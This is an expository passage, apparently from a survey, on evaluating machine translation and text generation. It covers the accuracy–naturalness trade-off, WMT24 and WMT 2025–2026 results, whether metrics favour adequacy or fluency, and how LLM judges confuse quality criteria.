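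The first result holds because a stricter naturalness requirement can only rule out systems, so the most accurate system that remains cannot be more accurate than the most accurate system in the original group.

For the second result, suppose one system has an accuracy of 90 and a distance of 4 from ordinary text, and another has an accuracy of 80 and a distance of 2. A third system that tosses a fair coin to choose between them for each text has an average accuracy of 85, and by the convexity condition its distance from ordinary text is at most 3. The best possible accuracy at a distance of 3 is therefore at least 85. The same argument works with a biased coin and any two points on the curve, so the curve never dips below a straight line between two of its points, which is what concave means.

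If a curve of this shape falls at all, a developer who starts from the most accurate system can gain some naturalness while losing little accuracy, but each further step loses more accuracy than the last. A developer moving in the other direction sacrifices the most naturalness for the final gains in accuracy.

Flamich and colleagues use the curve to explain why developers who tune a poor translation system for BLEU usually find that its output also becomes more natural. Such a system is far below the curve, so it can improve in both accuracy and naturalness. Close to the curve, a system can no longer improve in both, and more tuning for BLEU can make its text less natural.

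### Could one system be perfect at both?

The theorem alone does not prove that accuracy and naturalness conflict. A(N) never rises, but it can stay level, and the same one-step proof would work for any two qualities, even unrelated ones. If some system were both perfectly accurate and perfectly natural, A(N) would be flat and the theorem would still hold.

A translation system's output is perfectly natural only if it has exactly the same distribution as ordinary text. Flamich and colleagues argue that accuracy and naturalness conflict because the most accurate possible system is "exceedingly unlikely" to match that distribution exactly, if the standard for ordinary text is the same for every source language. Declaring the perfect translator's output to be the standard would guarantee a match, but they reject this because English translated from German and English translated from Swahili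 would then have to meet different standards of naturalness.

That is convincing for an exact match, but the definition makes it too easy for text to count as unnatural. A perfect translation of a year of Japanese newspapers would mention Tokyo much more often than English newspapers do. A reader could tell the two apart by subject matter even if every sentence were beautifully written, so the translation would be unnatural under the definition because of a difference no editor would want to fix. The theory allows evaluators to compare the translation with ordinary text on similar subjects, but then the standard starts to depend on the source texts again.

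A second difficulty is that a sentence often has several equally accurate translations. A system can then choose the most natural one, so accuracy and naturalness conflict only in sentences like the one about the teacher, where every fully accurate version sounds odd. Another theorem in the paper measures naturalness against human translations, which often sound translated themselves. It shows that when a source text has more than one possible translation, no metric can guarantee that the top-scoring systems will write like the human translators both on the given texts and on every slightly different mix of them. If all the translations people use score equally well, a system can get the top score by always picking the same one, even though its writing is then much less varied than theirs. This is a good argument against relying on the metric, but another system could still get the same top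 score and write naturally.

How much accuracy and naturalness conflict is an empirical question. Flamich and colleagues expect the conflict to be mild in translation between close languages, such as Spanish and Catalan, and more serious between distant ones, such as German and Japanese.

### 1,024 translations of every sentence

Nobody can search through all possible translation systems to find the true curve, so Flamich and colleagues approximated it. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English source text in the WMT24 test set. They measured accuracy with COMET and, separately, with the character-matching metric chrF. To measure naturalness, they used Gemma 2, a language model that assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text. Log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, is low when the wording is predictable. They compared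 the translations' log-perplexity with that of 20,000 entries from a collection of German news text.

For each source text, they then selected the candidate with the highest value of

accuracy + β × (average log-probability of the German text)

and averaged the results over the test set. With β close to zero, this selects the most accurate candidates, and with a very large β the most predictable ones. Going through the values in between produced a curve that falls and bends downwards, and they conclude that it verifies the theory.

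The shape of this curve is weak evidence, because the procedure could hardly have produced a different one. Raising β can only shift the selection towards predictable wording and away from accuracy, and choosing candidates by a weighted sum always traces the outer edge of their possible scores, which is concave. Any two metrics that rank different candidates highest for some sentences would give a similar curve. The experiment does confirm that COMET and Gemma 2 often give their highest scores to different translations, which the theory did not guarantee.

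The height of the curve is also uncertain. The method selects among finished candidates by their scores, and computing chrF and COMET requires the reference translation, which no real system has. Flamich and colleagues note that this makes the achievable region look larger than it is. The region may also look smaller than it is, because all the candidates came from one model, which may not have produced the best translation.

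Log-perplexity is also only a rough stand-in for naturalness. Two collections of text can be equally predictable on average and differ in every other way. Flamich and colleagues explain in an appendix that a language model's average score for a text depends on both how close the text is to ordinary language and how varied it is, so a system could improve the score by repeating safe phrases. In their experiment, every system's output was less predictable than the news text, so lower perplexity always counted as more natural. But the test set also contained social media posts, speech and literature, so a good translation of a joke or a line of dialogue could look unnatural because it doesn't sound like a newspaper.

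### Unbabel's system at WMT24

The systems entered in WMT24 give a better idea of how much the conflict between accuracy and naturalness matters in practice. Before the human evaluation, *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) ranked all the entries with two trained metrics, MetricX-23-XL and CometKiwi-DA-XL. It rescaled each metric so that the best system scored 1, then averaged the two. For English–German, the system from the translation company Unbabel scored 1.0, the best possible result, and the next four systems scored 1.8. Unbabel's system also led for many other language pairs.

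Kocmi and colleagues warned that this ranking, like the 2025 one, would favour systems that use such metrics to choose among candidate translations. Unbabel's system had done so with COMET. As Rei, Pombal and colleagues explain in *TOWER-V2* (2024), their language model wrote 100 candidates for each text. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chose the candidate that was on average most similar to the others according to COMET-22. Tuned reranking chose a candidate by combining several quality scores, including one from CometKiwi-XL, which belongs to the same family as a metric in the WMT ranking. The final system used the reranked translation only if it scored better on every quality measure, and otherwise kept the one from minimum Bayes risk decoding.

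Rei and colleagues were aware of the danger, so they left the MetricX family of metrics out of development and used one of its versions as their main test. They also had in-house linguists rate 100 samples for overall quality. The table shows the results for English–German.

| How the system chose a translation | MetricX error score (lower is better) | Linguists' rating (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
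| Word by word, without comparing candidates | 1.26 | 85.4 |
| Tuned reranking | 1.07 | 87.2 |
| Minimum Bayes risk decoding | 0.93 | 88.5 |
| Final two-step combination | 0.91 | not rated |

The linguists' preference for minimum Bayes risk decoding was statistically significant, so choosing translations by COMET made them better in the linguists' judgment as well as raising their COMET scores. But the linguists gave only one overall rating, which didn't show whether the translations had become more accurate, more natural or both.

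Unbabel's system ranked first on both metrics in the automatic ranking, but people judged other systems better in the WMT human evaluation. Flamich and colleagues plotted the WMT24 systems by their adequacy and fluency penalties for the three language pairs with MQM annotations. Unbabel's system did well on adequacy and worse on fluency. A developer could not have learned this from the automatic ranking or the single human score.

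Flamich and colleagues attribute the weaker fluency to the trade-off. That is one possible explanation, but they could not draw the curve for human judgements, so they could not measure how close any system was to it. Unbabel's system may have had room to become more fluent without losing adequacy, and COMET may have given the developers too little reason to try.

The plots also show that adequacy and fluency improved together among the weaker systems. Among the best ones, those with higher adequacy tended to have lower fluency, most clearly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. This fits the theory, but it partly follows from choosing the best systems by the Pareto front, where any two systems have opposite strengths by definition. A front with several systems on it shows that no existing system leads on both criteria, unlike in the English GEM task, where SaarLST did, but it doesn't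 rule out a future system that would.

WMT could run human evaluation on only 10 to 15 systems per language pair, and Kocmi and colleagues chose them partly by their automatic scores. For the remaining systems, the automatic ranking became the official one. If one of those systems produced unusually natural translations that the two metrics undervalued, no annotator would have seen them.

### Why the two criteria can seem to go together

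Researchers on translation quality have often found accuracy and fluency to be closely correlated, even though the two can conflict. Lim and colleagues found both patterns in the same ratings. They converted the MQM annotations of WMT translations into an accuracy rating and a fluency rating, each starting at 25 and losing the penalty points for errors of that kind. Over the whole collection, the two ratings correlated at 0.39. But for most source sentences, the correlation across their translations was negative.

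This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds over a whole collection disappears or changes direction within the groups that make it up. Here, each group contains the translations of one sentence, and a likely cause is that some sentences are harder to translate than others. Suppose one translation of an easy sentence is rated 24 for accuracy and 25 for fluency, and another is rated 25 for accuracy and 24 for fluency. For a hard sentence, one translation is rated 14 for accuracy and 17 for fluency, and another is rated 17 and 14. The more accurate translation of each sentence is less fluent, but the correlation between accuracy and fluency over all four translations is 0.88 because both translations of the hard sentence score low on both criteria.

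In one of Lim and colleagues' real examples, different systems translated the sentence "I issued you a refund of the book" into German as follows.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 | 48.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 | 49.0 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 | 48.0 |

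The first version uses the verb for "gave", which is less exact than "issued". The last uses the exact verb, but in a past tense that Germans typically use only in formal writing. These two versions have opposite faults and the same sum. The middle version gives up a little on each criterion and has the highest sum, so some compromises are better than others even when the criteria conflict.

Lim and colleagues found the same reversal when they replaced human ratings with the probabilities of a translation model. For accuracy they used the probability of the source given the translation, p(x|y), and for fluency the probability of the translation by itself, p(y). In three collections of human and machine translations, the two correlated at between 0.63 and 0.69 overall, but negatively for most individual sentences. They give a simple reason to expect this. By Bayes' rule, the probability of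 a translation given its source is proportional to the product of the two:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) × p(y)

A competent translator chooses among versions that are all about equally good. If overall quality is accuracy multiplied by naturalness, that product hardly varies among these versions, so a more accurate one has to be less natural.

This reasoning depends on comparing only good translations, and any two qualities would conflict among items chosen because the product of those qualities is high. When Lim and colleagues included poor translations in a simulation, most source texts still showed a conflict, though not in the simplest version of the simulation. A bigger problem is that the model's probabilities don't explain the human ratings well. The sentences with the strongest conflict in the model's probabilities were not the ones with the strongest conflict in the human ratings. Length may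 be part of the reason, because the model gives a longer translation a lower probability even if it is perfectly idiomatic.

The evidence from human ratings has its own weaknesses. In a second collection, of translations by students of Russian–English translation, the overall correlation was about zero (−0.09) instead of positive, so the reversal was weaker. Lim and colleagues suspect that too many of these translations had the maximum rating. MQM might also create some of the apparent conflict, because annotators file each error under one category. If they call a clumsy word a mistranslation in one version and bad style in another, the first version loses accuracy and the second loses fluency for the same fault. Lim and colleagues compared their results with randomly shuffled ratings, which rules out chance but not this kind of inconsistency.

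Even so, the result undermines the main argument that raters can't tell the two criteria apart. Hard sentences cause errors of both kinds, so we would expect a positive correlation over a whole collection even if raters separated the criteria perfectly. If raters confused accuracy with fluency, the two ratings should also rise and fall together among translations of the same sentence, where difficulty is constant, but mostly one rises as the other falls. The crowdworkers in the GEM task also gave RDFpyrealb high marks for faithfulness and low marks for language.

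Raters may separate accuracy from naturalness better under some protocols than others. MQM annotators label each error by type, and error types are easier to keep apart than two ratings on a scale. The older complaints that raters confuse the two criteria were about scale ratings.

Accuracy and naturalness can conflict within sentences without producing differences between systems. A system that is too literal in one sentence and too free in the next may end up with average scores for both. Only a system that consistently leans the same way, as Unbabel's seems to have done, will stand out when each criterion is averaged over a test set. The many discordant pairs that Shayegh and colleagues found in WMT data suggest that such leanings are common.

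Lim and colleagues propose having raters score accuracy and fluency separately, as a compromise between detailed MQM annotation and one cheap overall score. Developers could then train metrics such as COMET, which learn from overall ratings, to give separate accuracy and fluency scores.

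## Translation metrics: which criterion the score favours

On every discordant pair, a single score's ranking must match the ranking by either adequacy or fluency. Shayegh and colleagues measured which of the two it usually matches, using five sets of WMT translations with MQM annotations. They split the penalties into adequacy and fluency as Flamich and colleagues had done.

The total MQM penalty, the human score that researchers use to test metrics, also favours one criterion when the criteria rank a pair differently. The table gives the number of these discordant pairs in each set, and its last column shows how often the total ranked them as adequacy did.

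| Data set | Discordant pairs | Variance, adequacy | Variance, fluency | Total agrees with adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2023 | 17 of 66 (26%) | 0.31 | 0.06 | 94% |
| Chinese–English 2023 | 35 of 105 (33%) | 0.23 | 0.03 | 91% |
| English–German 2024 | 38 of 136 (28%) | 0.24 | 0.11 | 55% |
| English–Spanish 2024 | 23 of 78 (29%) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 87% |
| Japanese–Chinese 2024 | 20 of 78 (26%) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 100% |
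| Average | 28% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 86% |

The annotators recorded both kinds of error, but the total for the Japanese–Chinese systems showed only how they ranked on adequacy.

### Why the total follows adequacy

The total is the sum of the two penalties, so on a discordant pair it follows the criterion with the larger gap. Suppose two systems have these average penalties, where lower is better:

System P: 1 for adequacy + 2 for fluency = 3

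System Q: 3 for adequacy + 1 for fluency = 4

System P is better than system Q on adequacy by two points and worse on fluency by one, so P leads by one point overall. If both systems lost another five points for fluency, P's lead would stay the same. The ranking depends on how much the systems differ on each criterion, not on how many errors they share.

The variance of the systems' scores is proportional to the average squared gap between two systems, so it measures how much the systems differ. On average, it was three times as large for adequacy as for fluency, which makes a typical adequacy gap about 1.7 times as large as a typical fluency gap. If the gaps followed a bell curve and the adequacy gaps were unrelated to the fluency gaps, the adequacy gap would be larger in two thirds of the pairs. The actual figure was 86 percent, so the average variances predict which criterion usually has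 the larger gap better than they predict how often it does. English–German and English–Spanish in 2024 had almost the same ratio of variances, but the total agreed with adequacy on 55 percent of the discordant pairs in one and 87 percent in the other.

Adequacy scores could vary more for two reasons. One is that annotators treat adequacy errors as more serious. In the English–German data for 2024, segments with adequacy errors lost 5.6 points for them on average, while segments with fluency errors lost 2.8. The other is that the systems WMT happened to test differed more in adequacy. Shayegh and colleagues tried to isolate the second reason with the F-statistic:

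F = variation between systems / variation within systems

F divides the variance between systems by the variance within them, so doubling every adequacy penalty would quadruple both and leave F unchanged. F averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, and it was higher for adequacy in all five data sets. Shayegh and colleagues conclude that the choice of systems adds to the dominance of adequacy. However, F is an imperfect measure of how much systems differ, because the variance within a system includes the annotators' inconsistency. If annotators agree less about awkward phrasing than about mistranslation, F will be lower for fluency even when the systems differ just as much in fluency as in adequacy.

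### Where the metrics stand

The simplest way to find which criterion a metric favours is to look only at the discordant pairs. On concordant pairs, where the criteria agree, a metric can be right or wrong but can't favour either criterion. The table gives averages over the five data sets, with the lowest and highest single results. The last two rows are programs that use neither the source sentence nor a reference. Gemma 3 is a language model whose log-perplexity serves as a measure of fluency, and FluencyX is a metric that Shayegh and colleagues trained only on fluency penalties.

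| Metric | Agrees with adequacy, discordant pairs | Range over the data sets | Correct on concordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 78% | 65–94% | 92% |
| BLEU | 71% | 43–88% | 74% |
| COMET-22 | 67% | 48–88% | 90% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% | 42–94% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 | 38% | 9–65% | 81% |
| FluencyX | 22% | 9–35% | 84% |

All four ordinary metrics favour adequacy. In the wind forecasts, BLEU scores instead rose with clarity and not with accuracy. But translation systems, unlike SumTime and Template, don't choose their own content.

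The percentages are hard to compare without the last column, because errors pull every metric towards 50 percent. A program that ranked systems at random would agree with each criterion half the time and look perfectly balanced. This effect helps explain why no metric agreed with adequacy as often as the human total did. MetricX-24 was right on 94 percent of the concordant pairs, so its 64 percent is stronger evidence of a fairly balanced metric than the same figure would be from a less accurate one.

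FluencyX ranked 84 percent of the concordant pairs correctly without access to the source text. Systems that write badly also tend to mistranslate, so a metric that scores only the prose can rank most pairs of systems correctly.

Shayegh and colleagues checked these results in two other ways. The first was a chart they call the SPA (soft pairwise accuracy) plane, which plots each metric by how well it agrees with the human fluency scores and with the human adequacy scores. A metric that measured only adequacy would still agree somewhat with fluency, just as summarisation metrics agreed with coherence scores by tracking relevance. To show how much agreement this produces, they mixed the human adequacy scores with increasing amounts of random noise and drew a line through the results. A metric on that line agrees with fluency only because fluency is correlated with adequacy. They drew a second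 line the same way from the fluency scores. FluencyX and Gemma 3 were close to the fluency line. The other metrics leaned towards adequacy, the COMET family more than the MetricX family.

The second check compared individual translations of the same segment that had equal fluency penalties but different adequacy penalties, and measured how much the metric's score changed per penalty point. It then reversed the roles of the two criteria. One point of adequacy changed the MetricX-24 score about 1.5 times as much as one point of fluency. The ratio was about 1.6 for BLEU and roughly 1.7 for COMET-22, but only about 0.4 for Gemma 3. In the human total, a point of either criterion counts the same by definition. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on how much the systems differ on each criterion. After Shayegh and colleagues rescaled the figures to make metrics comparable, FluencyX appeared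 more sensitive to adequacy than to fluency, an odd result that they don't explain.

The results for single data sets are much less reliable than the averages. MetricX-24 agreed with adequacy on 94 percent of the discordant pairs for English–German in 2023 and on 42 percent for the same languages a year later. The first set had only 17 such pairs and the second had 38, and the pairs overlap, so one misjudged system can change many of them at once. Shayegh and Kazemi later left out the 2023 English–German set because annotators had filed many of its errors under "other".

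The annotations are also noisy. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports how closely human annotators agreed on which stretches of text were errors in WMT's 2023 data. Their F1 score was at most 0.51, where 1 means identical marks. Averaging over hundreds of segments removes much of this noise, but a difference of a few points between two metrics' leanings still means little.

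### Testing the metrics on artificial systems

If the total human score follows adequacy, the metrics that agree with it best should also follow adequacy. To test this, Shayegh and colleagues rearranged existing translations into artificial systems that differed about as much in fluency as in adequacy. For each segment, they sorted the real systems' translations by adequacy penalty. The first artificial system got the most adequate translation of every segment, the second got the next most adequate, and so on. Twelve real systems produced twelve artificial ones, ranging from excellent to very poor in adequacy. A second group, sorted by fluency penalty, covered the same range in fluency.

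The balanced test combined the two groups and left out the real systems. Its F-statistics were 94 for adequacy and 72 for fluency, much closer to each other than in the original data. In most of the data sets, at least half of the pairs were now discordant, because a system assembled for its adequacy can have any level of fluency.

The table shows results for two of the thirteen metrics. The second is a version of MetricX that Shayegh and colleagues trained only on MQM annotations.

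| | Pairwise accuracy, original | Pairwise accuracy, balanced | Soft pairwise accuracy, original | Soft pairwise accuracy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 0.889 (1st) | 0.805 (7th) | 0.862 (5th) | 0.815 (7th) |
| Their MetricX | 0.862 (7th) | 0.833 (3rd) | 0.845 (8th) | 0.829 (3rd) |

Shayegh and colleagues conclude that a metric does well when it favours the same criterion as the test. The results on the original data fit this conclusion. CometKiwi XXL was no better than their MetricX on the concordant pairs, so its lead came from the discordant pairs, where it agreed with adequacy 78 percent of the time and their MetricX 58 percent.

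The fall to seventh place is harder to explain this way. In the balanced test, CometKiwi XXL agreed with adequacy on 73 percent of the discordant pairs and the human total did so on 74 percent, so they favoured adequacy almost equally. A metric trained only on adequacy penalties came first, which is unexpected in a test that no longer rewards favouring adequacy. The ranks also exaggerate the changes, because the top seven metrics in the original test were within 0.027 of each other, or two to three system pairs per data set.

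Shayegh and Kazemi also found that the artificial systems distort the confidence estimates behind soft pairwise accuracy because their quality is unnaturally uniform. A real system translates some segments well and others badly, but a system made only of the best translations, or only of the worst, varies much less.

Their alternative keeps the real systems but gives some of them more weight. They describe the balance of a test by

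β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

With the average variances in the five data sets, β would be 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. Giving more weight to systems that are alike in adequacy but differ in fluency lowers β. The user picks a value of β, and the program finds the weights closest to equal that produce it, but some values can't be reached. In the Japanese–Chinese data, few pairs of systems differ mainly in fluency, which limits how far reweighting can lower β.

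Versions of MetricX and of xCOMET, another trained metric, repeatedly swapped places as β changed for Chinese–English in 2023, but their order hardly changed for English–German in 2024. Shayegh and Kazemi picked these two data sets to illustrate both outcomes, so the results don't show which is more common. They also found that removing systems at random changed the ranking of metrics, and that the balance between adequacy and fluency was not the main cause of this change. A developer choosing a metric should therefore be wary of small differences, even after deciding how much fluency matters.

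### Is it wrong to favour adequacy?

There is a good case for favouring adequacy. Readers who don't know the source language can see that a sentence is clumsy, but they need an evaluation of adequacy to learn that it has lost a "not". *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about recent systems, whose fluent output can hide errors that can be found only by comparing it with the source. The people who used the wind forecasts also chose accuracy over ease of reading about three times as often as the reverse.

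The case for favouring adequacy over fluency is much weaker for a novel or an advertisement. Fluency can matter for practical texts too. Shayegh and Kazemi cite a 2018 pilot study in which Martindale and Carpuat found that fluency affected users' trust separately from adequacy. Readers may ignore an accurate safety notice if its awkward wording makes them distrust it.

The stronger objection is that nobody chose the present balance. It partly reflects which errors the annotators consider serious, and Shayegh and colleagues did not change that part. The rest depends on which systems entered the competition, so a different set of entrants could shift the balance towards fluency and change which metrics rank highest. Researchers then use those metrics to develop new systems, which can acquire the same bias.

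Shayegh and colleagues take no position on whether to remove this second part. Shayegh and Kazemi gave up on removing it because no one knows what a representative set of translation systems would look like, and without one it is impossible to say how much of the leaning is bias. They suggest that users decide for themselves. A hospital, for example, could write a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more adequate and the other slightly more fluent, choose the one it prefers in each pair, and adjust β until the test favours metrics that make the same choices.

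### What WMT changed in 2025 and 2026

This kind of adjustment requires human scores for each criterion, and WMT now collects fewer of them. Lavie and colleagues report that in 2025 only two of the 16 language pairs, Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean, had MQM annotations. The other 14 had only WMT's usual 0–100 scores from error span annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark errors as minor or major but not by type. WMT tested the metrics against one human score, so the main results don't show which criterion a metric follows.

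For the same campaign, teams built test sets to expose particular weaknesses, and some metrics gave high scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. A leaning towards adequacy therefore offers only limited protection against this. Shayegh and colleagues measured the metrics' leanings on the mistakes of real, mostly competent systems, and a metric can behave quite differently on other kinds of error.

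WMT announced that people would judge every system except broken outliers in its 2026 evaluation, so a natural-sounding system no longer needs good automatic scores to reach the annotators. But weaker systems will get fewer judgements as the evaluation proceeds, so their scores will be less certain.

The annotators also see three translations side by side, a method that *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested on English–Japanese translations. Compared with showing one translation at a time, it cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two annotators' scores from 20 to 17 points. This makes scoring faster and more consistent, but the result is still a single score that doesn't separate the criteria.

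The new scoring guide combines meaning and naturalness in a single score. A translation in the top band, from 85 to 100, has "complete meaning transfer" and is "perfectly natural", while one in the band from 25 to 40 conveys only part of the meaning and is "often unnatural". A translation that conveys everything but often sounds unnatural fits the top band for meaning and the lower one for naturalness. Two annotators who agree about its faults could therefore give it scores 50 points apart if they disagree about which criterion matters more.

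Severity can't replace the missing categories. The guidelines somewhat favour adequacy, since they give awkward phrasing as an example of a minor error and incorrect information as an example of a major one. But confusing wording is also a major error, and a slight inaccuracy can be minor. WMT also added a criterion by giving systems instructions about formality, terminology, file format and the like, and counting it as a translation error when a system ignored them. A faithful, well-written translation could now lose points for being too informal or breaking the format of a data file.

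Nobody can use the published annotations to separate the criteria afterwards. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the error category field is empty for all 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems. Omissions may be a partial exception, because the guidelines require annotators to mark missing text with a special tag. Someone could perhaps count those tags for each system, but could not divide the remaining errors into mistranslations and bad style.

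In its 2026 tests, WMT ranks metrics by how well they predict the contrastive ESA scores of segments and systems. In a separate test, programs have to find the errors in a translation and label each as minor or major. They may also name the type of error, but WMT states that this has no effect on the evaluation, so a program that can tell a mistranslation from an awkward phrase gains nothing in the ranking by doing so.

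ESA may also leave many errors unmarked. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's ESA annotations with those from RATE, a more detailed protocol. The RATE annotators marked 90 percent of the errors in the ESA data, but the ESA annotators marked only 21 percent of the errors in the RATE data. Some of the additional errors may be trivial, since RATE has a severity level for negligible or arguable ones.

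WMT covers more than 20 language pairs this year, so its choice to avoid the extra cost of MQM is understandable. But a smaller study can report separate results for accuracy and fluency. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) tests automatic evaluators on pairs of translations of the same source and reports how often they identify the more accurate translation, the more fluent one and the one with the better MQM score.

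## Automatic scores for each criterion

The metrics that WMT compared give one number per translation, but an automatic evaluator can also give several. If a program scored fluency and faithfulness separately, and each score depended only on its own criterion, a developer would learn most of what separate human ratings show at a fraction of the cost. The problem would then be reporting only one score, rather than automating the evaluation.

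Whether automatic scores for each criterion show how systems differ depends on what each score measures. As with the summary metrics, a good correlation with human ratings on each criterion can't establish this, because an automatic evaluator could compute one overall score for each text and report it for every criterion.

### Damaging one criterion at a time

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, proposed a more direct test, similar to the one that Ernst and colleagues later used on summaries. They took a good text, damaged it on one criterion and compared the fall in the metric's score with the fall that people thought it deserved. Let p be the original text and p̂ the damaged one, h the human score and f the metric's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

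deviation = (h(p̂) − h(p)) − (f(p̂) − f(p))

A deviation of zero means that the metric reacted as strongly as people did. A negative one means that it reacted too little.

The table shows two of their example sentences, one damaged in fluency and the other in faithfulness. The undamaged sentence is assumed to be the reference text as well, so ROUGE-1 (shared single words) and ROUGE-2 (shared two-word sequences) both start at 1. The human scores are invented.

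| | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | We play badminton every evening. | Cameron is the director of Titanic. |
| Damaged | We badminton every evening play. | Kate is the director of Titanic. |
| Change in human score | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| Change in ROUGE-1 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Deviation of ROUGE-1 | −0.50 | −0.73 |
| Change in ROUGE-2 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Deviation of ROUGE-2 | 0 | −0.70 |

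ROUGE-2 changes exactly as the invented raters' scores do for the jumbled sentence, but it changes far too little for the false one. ROUGE-1 doesn't change at all for the jumbled sentence.

Sai and colleagues wrote 34 rules for damaging or harmlessly changing texts. The rules covered 18 criteria in six tasks: translation, summarisation, data-to-text generation, dialogue, question writing and image captioning. Fifteen annotators with a background in language processing gave each rule a penalty from 0 to 10, and the researchers ran 25 metrics on the changed texts.

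No metric responded adequately to every kind of damage. BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, which all use the language model BERT, were among the metrics that correlated best with human ratings, but their scores fell far too little when a translation had an added "not" or a changed name or number. BLEURT and MoverScore reacted properly to jumbled word order, but BERTScore did not. In data-to-text generation, most metrics failed to detect irrelevant additions and missing names, the faults that matter most in that task.

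These results cover the metrics of 2021, before LLM judges. The human judgments in the test were also rough, because annotators gave each rule a single penalty, so changing the name of a film's director counted as much as changing the name of someone mentioned in passing.

For evaluators with several scores, the test also needs to check that damaging a text on one criterion lowers the score for that criterion and leaves the others unchanged. A single score could pass everything in the checklist by falling by the right amount for every fault, but its users still couldn't tell a grammatical error from a false statement.

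### How an evaluator scores one criterion

UniEval, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, scores each criterion by giving a trained language model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a summary is coherent. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The developers trained the model partly on good texts that they had damaged on one criterion. This should help it distinguish the criteria, at least for the kinds of damage in its training data, but real systems may make quite different mistakes.

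G-Eval (2023) uses a general language model and needs no such training. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, describe how it works. The prompt explains the task, defines one criterion, lists the steps to follow, gives the text and ends with a form for a score from 1 to 5. The program then reads the probability that the model assigns to each possible score and takes the average:

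score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the scores 3, 4 and 5, the weighted average is 4.2. Such averages can distinguish between two texts that would otherwise both have received a 4.

Claim checking works differently, because it never asks for an opinion of the whole text. FActScore (2023) splits a text into short single claims, checks each one against a source and calculates

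score = supported claims / all claims

One summary in SummEval says that the pundit Paul Merson came on with seven minutes left of a goalless draw with Burnley, that Andros Townsend scored in the 89th minute, and that Merson had "another dig" at Townsend. In the article, Townsend was the substitute and nobody scored. The summary can be split into four claims: Merson came on late, the match was a goalless draw with Burnley, Townsend scored, and Merson had another dig at Townsend. The article supports the second and fourth, so the score is 0.5.

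This calculation hardly depends on the summary's style, which helps explain why Li and Chaturvedi found that the other criteria had little effect on claim checks.

In claim checking, a text with a single true claim scores 1.0 however much it leaves out. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* by measuring errors and coverage separately. They used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find errors in texts on topics such as weather, ice hockey and mobile phones, and ran another check on how much of the data each text conveyed. When they trained a model on restaurant descriptions instead of WebNLG, its error counts were competitive in some of the simpler domains, but it covered substantially less of the data. Error counts alone would not have shown this difference in those domains.

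### False facts that lower the fluency score

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) report in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* that GPT-3.5's scores for different criteria in the SummEval data were much more alike than the experts' scores were. Its score for one criterion sometimes agreed better with the experts' ratings of another criterion than with their ratings of the same one. The average correlation with the experts over the four criteria, 0.52, did not reveal this. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of LLM judges, treats such mixing as a failure of discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure of one thing should not also respond to something else.

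To find out what caused the overlap, Hu and colleagues designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one criterion and any broader criterion that includes it. They had GPT-4 apply them to 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. One original summary says that Josh wants a tablet and that Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple. An edit to the grammar turns this into "Josh want to buying a tablet". An edit to the facts keeps the English correct but has Brian call Apple the best brand and warn Josh against Samsung.

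Forty annotators checked a sample to see which criteria each edit affected. With the most detailed definitions, their judgements matched the design in 94.4 percent of cases. The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 took off for five of the edits when given those definitions.

| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb forms | 2.43 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
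| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 2.52 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| One sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Conflicting facts lowered GPT-3.5's fluency score by more than wrong verb forms did, which could reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose one system contradicts its source in a quarter of its texts but never makes a grammatical mistake, while another gets its verbs wrong in a quarter of its texts but is always faithful. If their errors were like those in the test, the first would lose 0.70 points for fluency on average and the second 0.61, so GPT-3.5 would rate the grammatically perfect system as less fluent.

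Fluency errors affected the faithfulness score much less than faithfulness errors affected the fluency score. Spelling mistakes lowered the fluency score by 3.27 points and the faithfulness score by 0.69, about a fifth as much. A clumsy but faithful system would therefore have kept most of its lead on faithfulness.

GPT-3.5's scores also barely changed in response to some faults. Putting the sentences in the wrong order lowered the coherence score by only 0.15 points, and deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness score by 0.11. Two systems that differed mainly in how much they left out would have received almost the same scores on every criterion.

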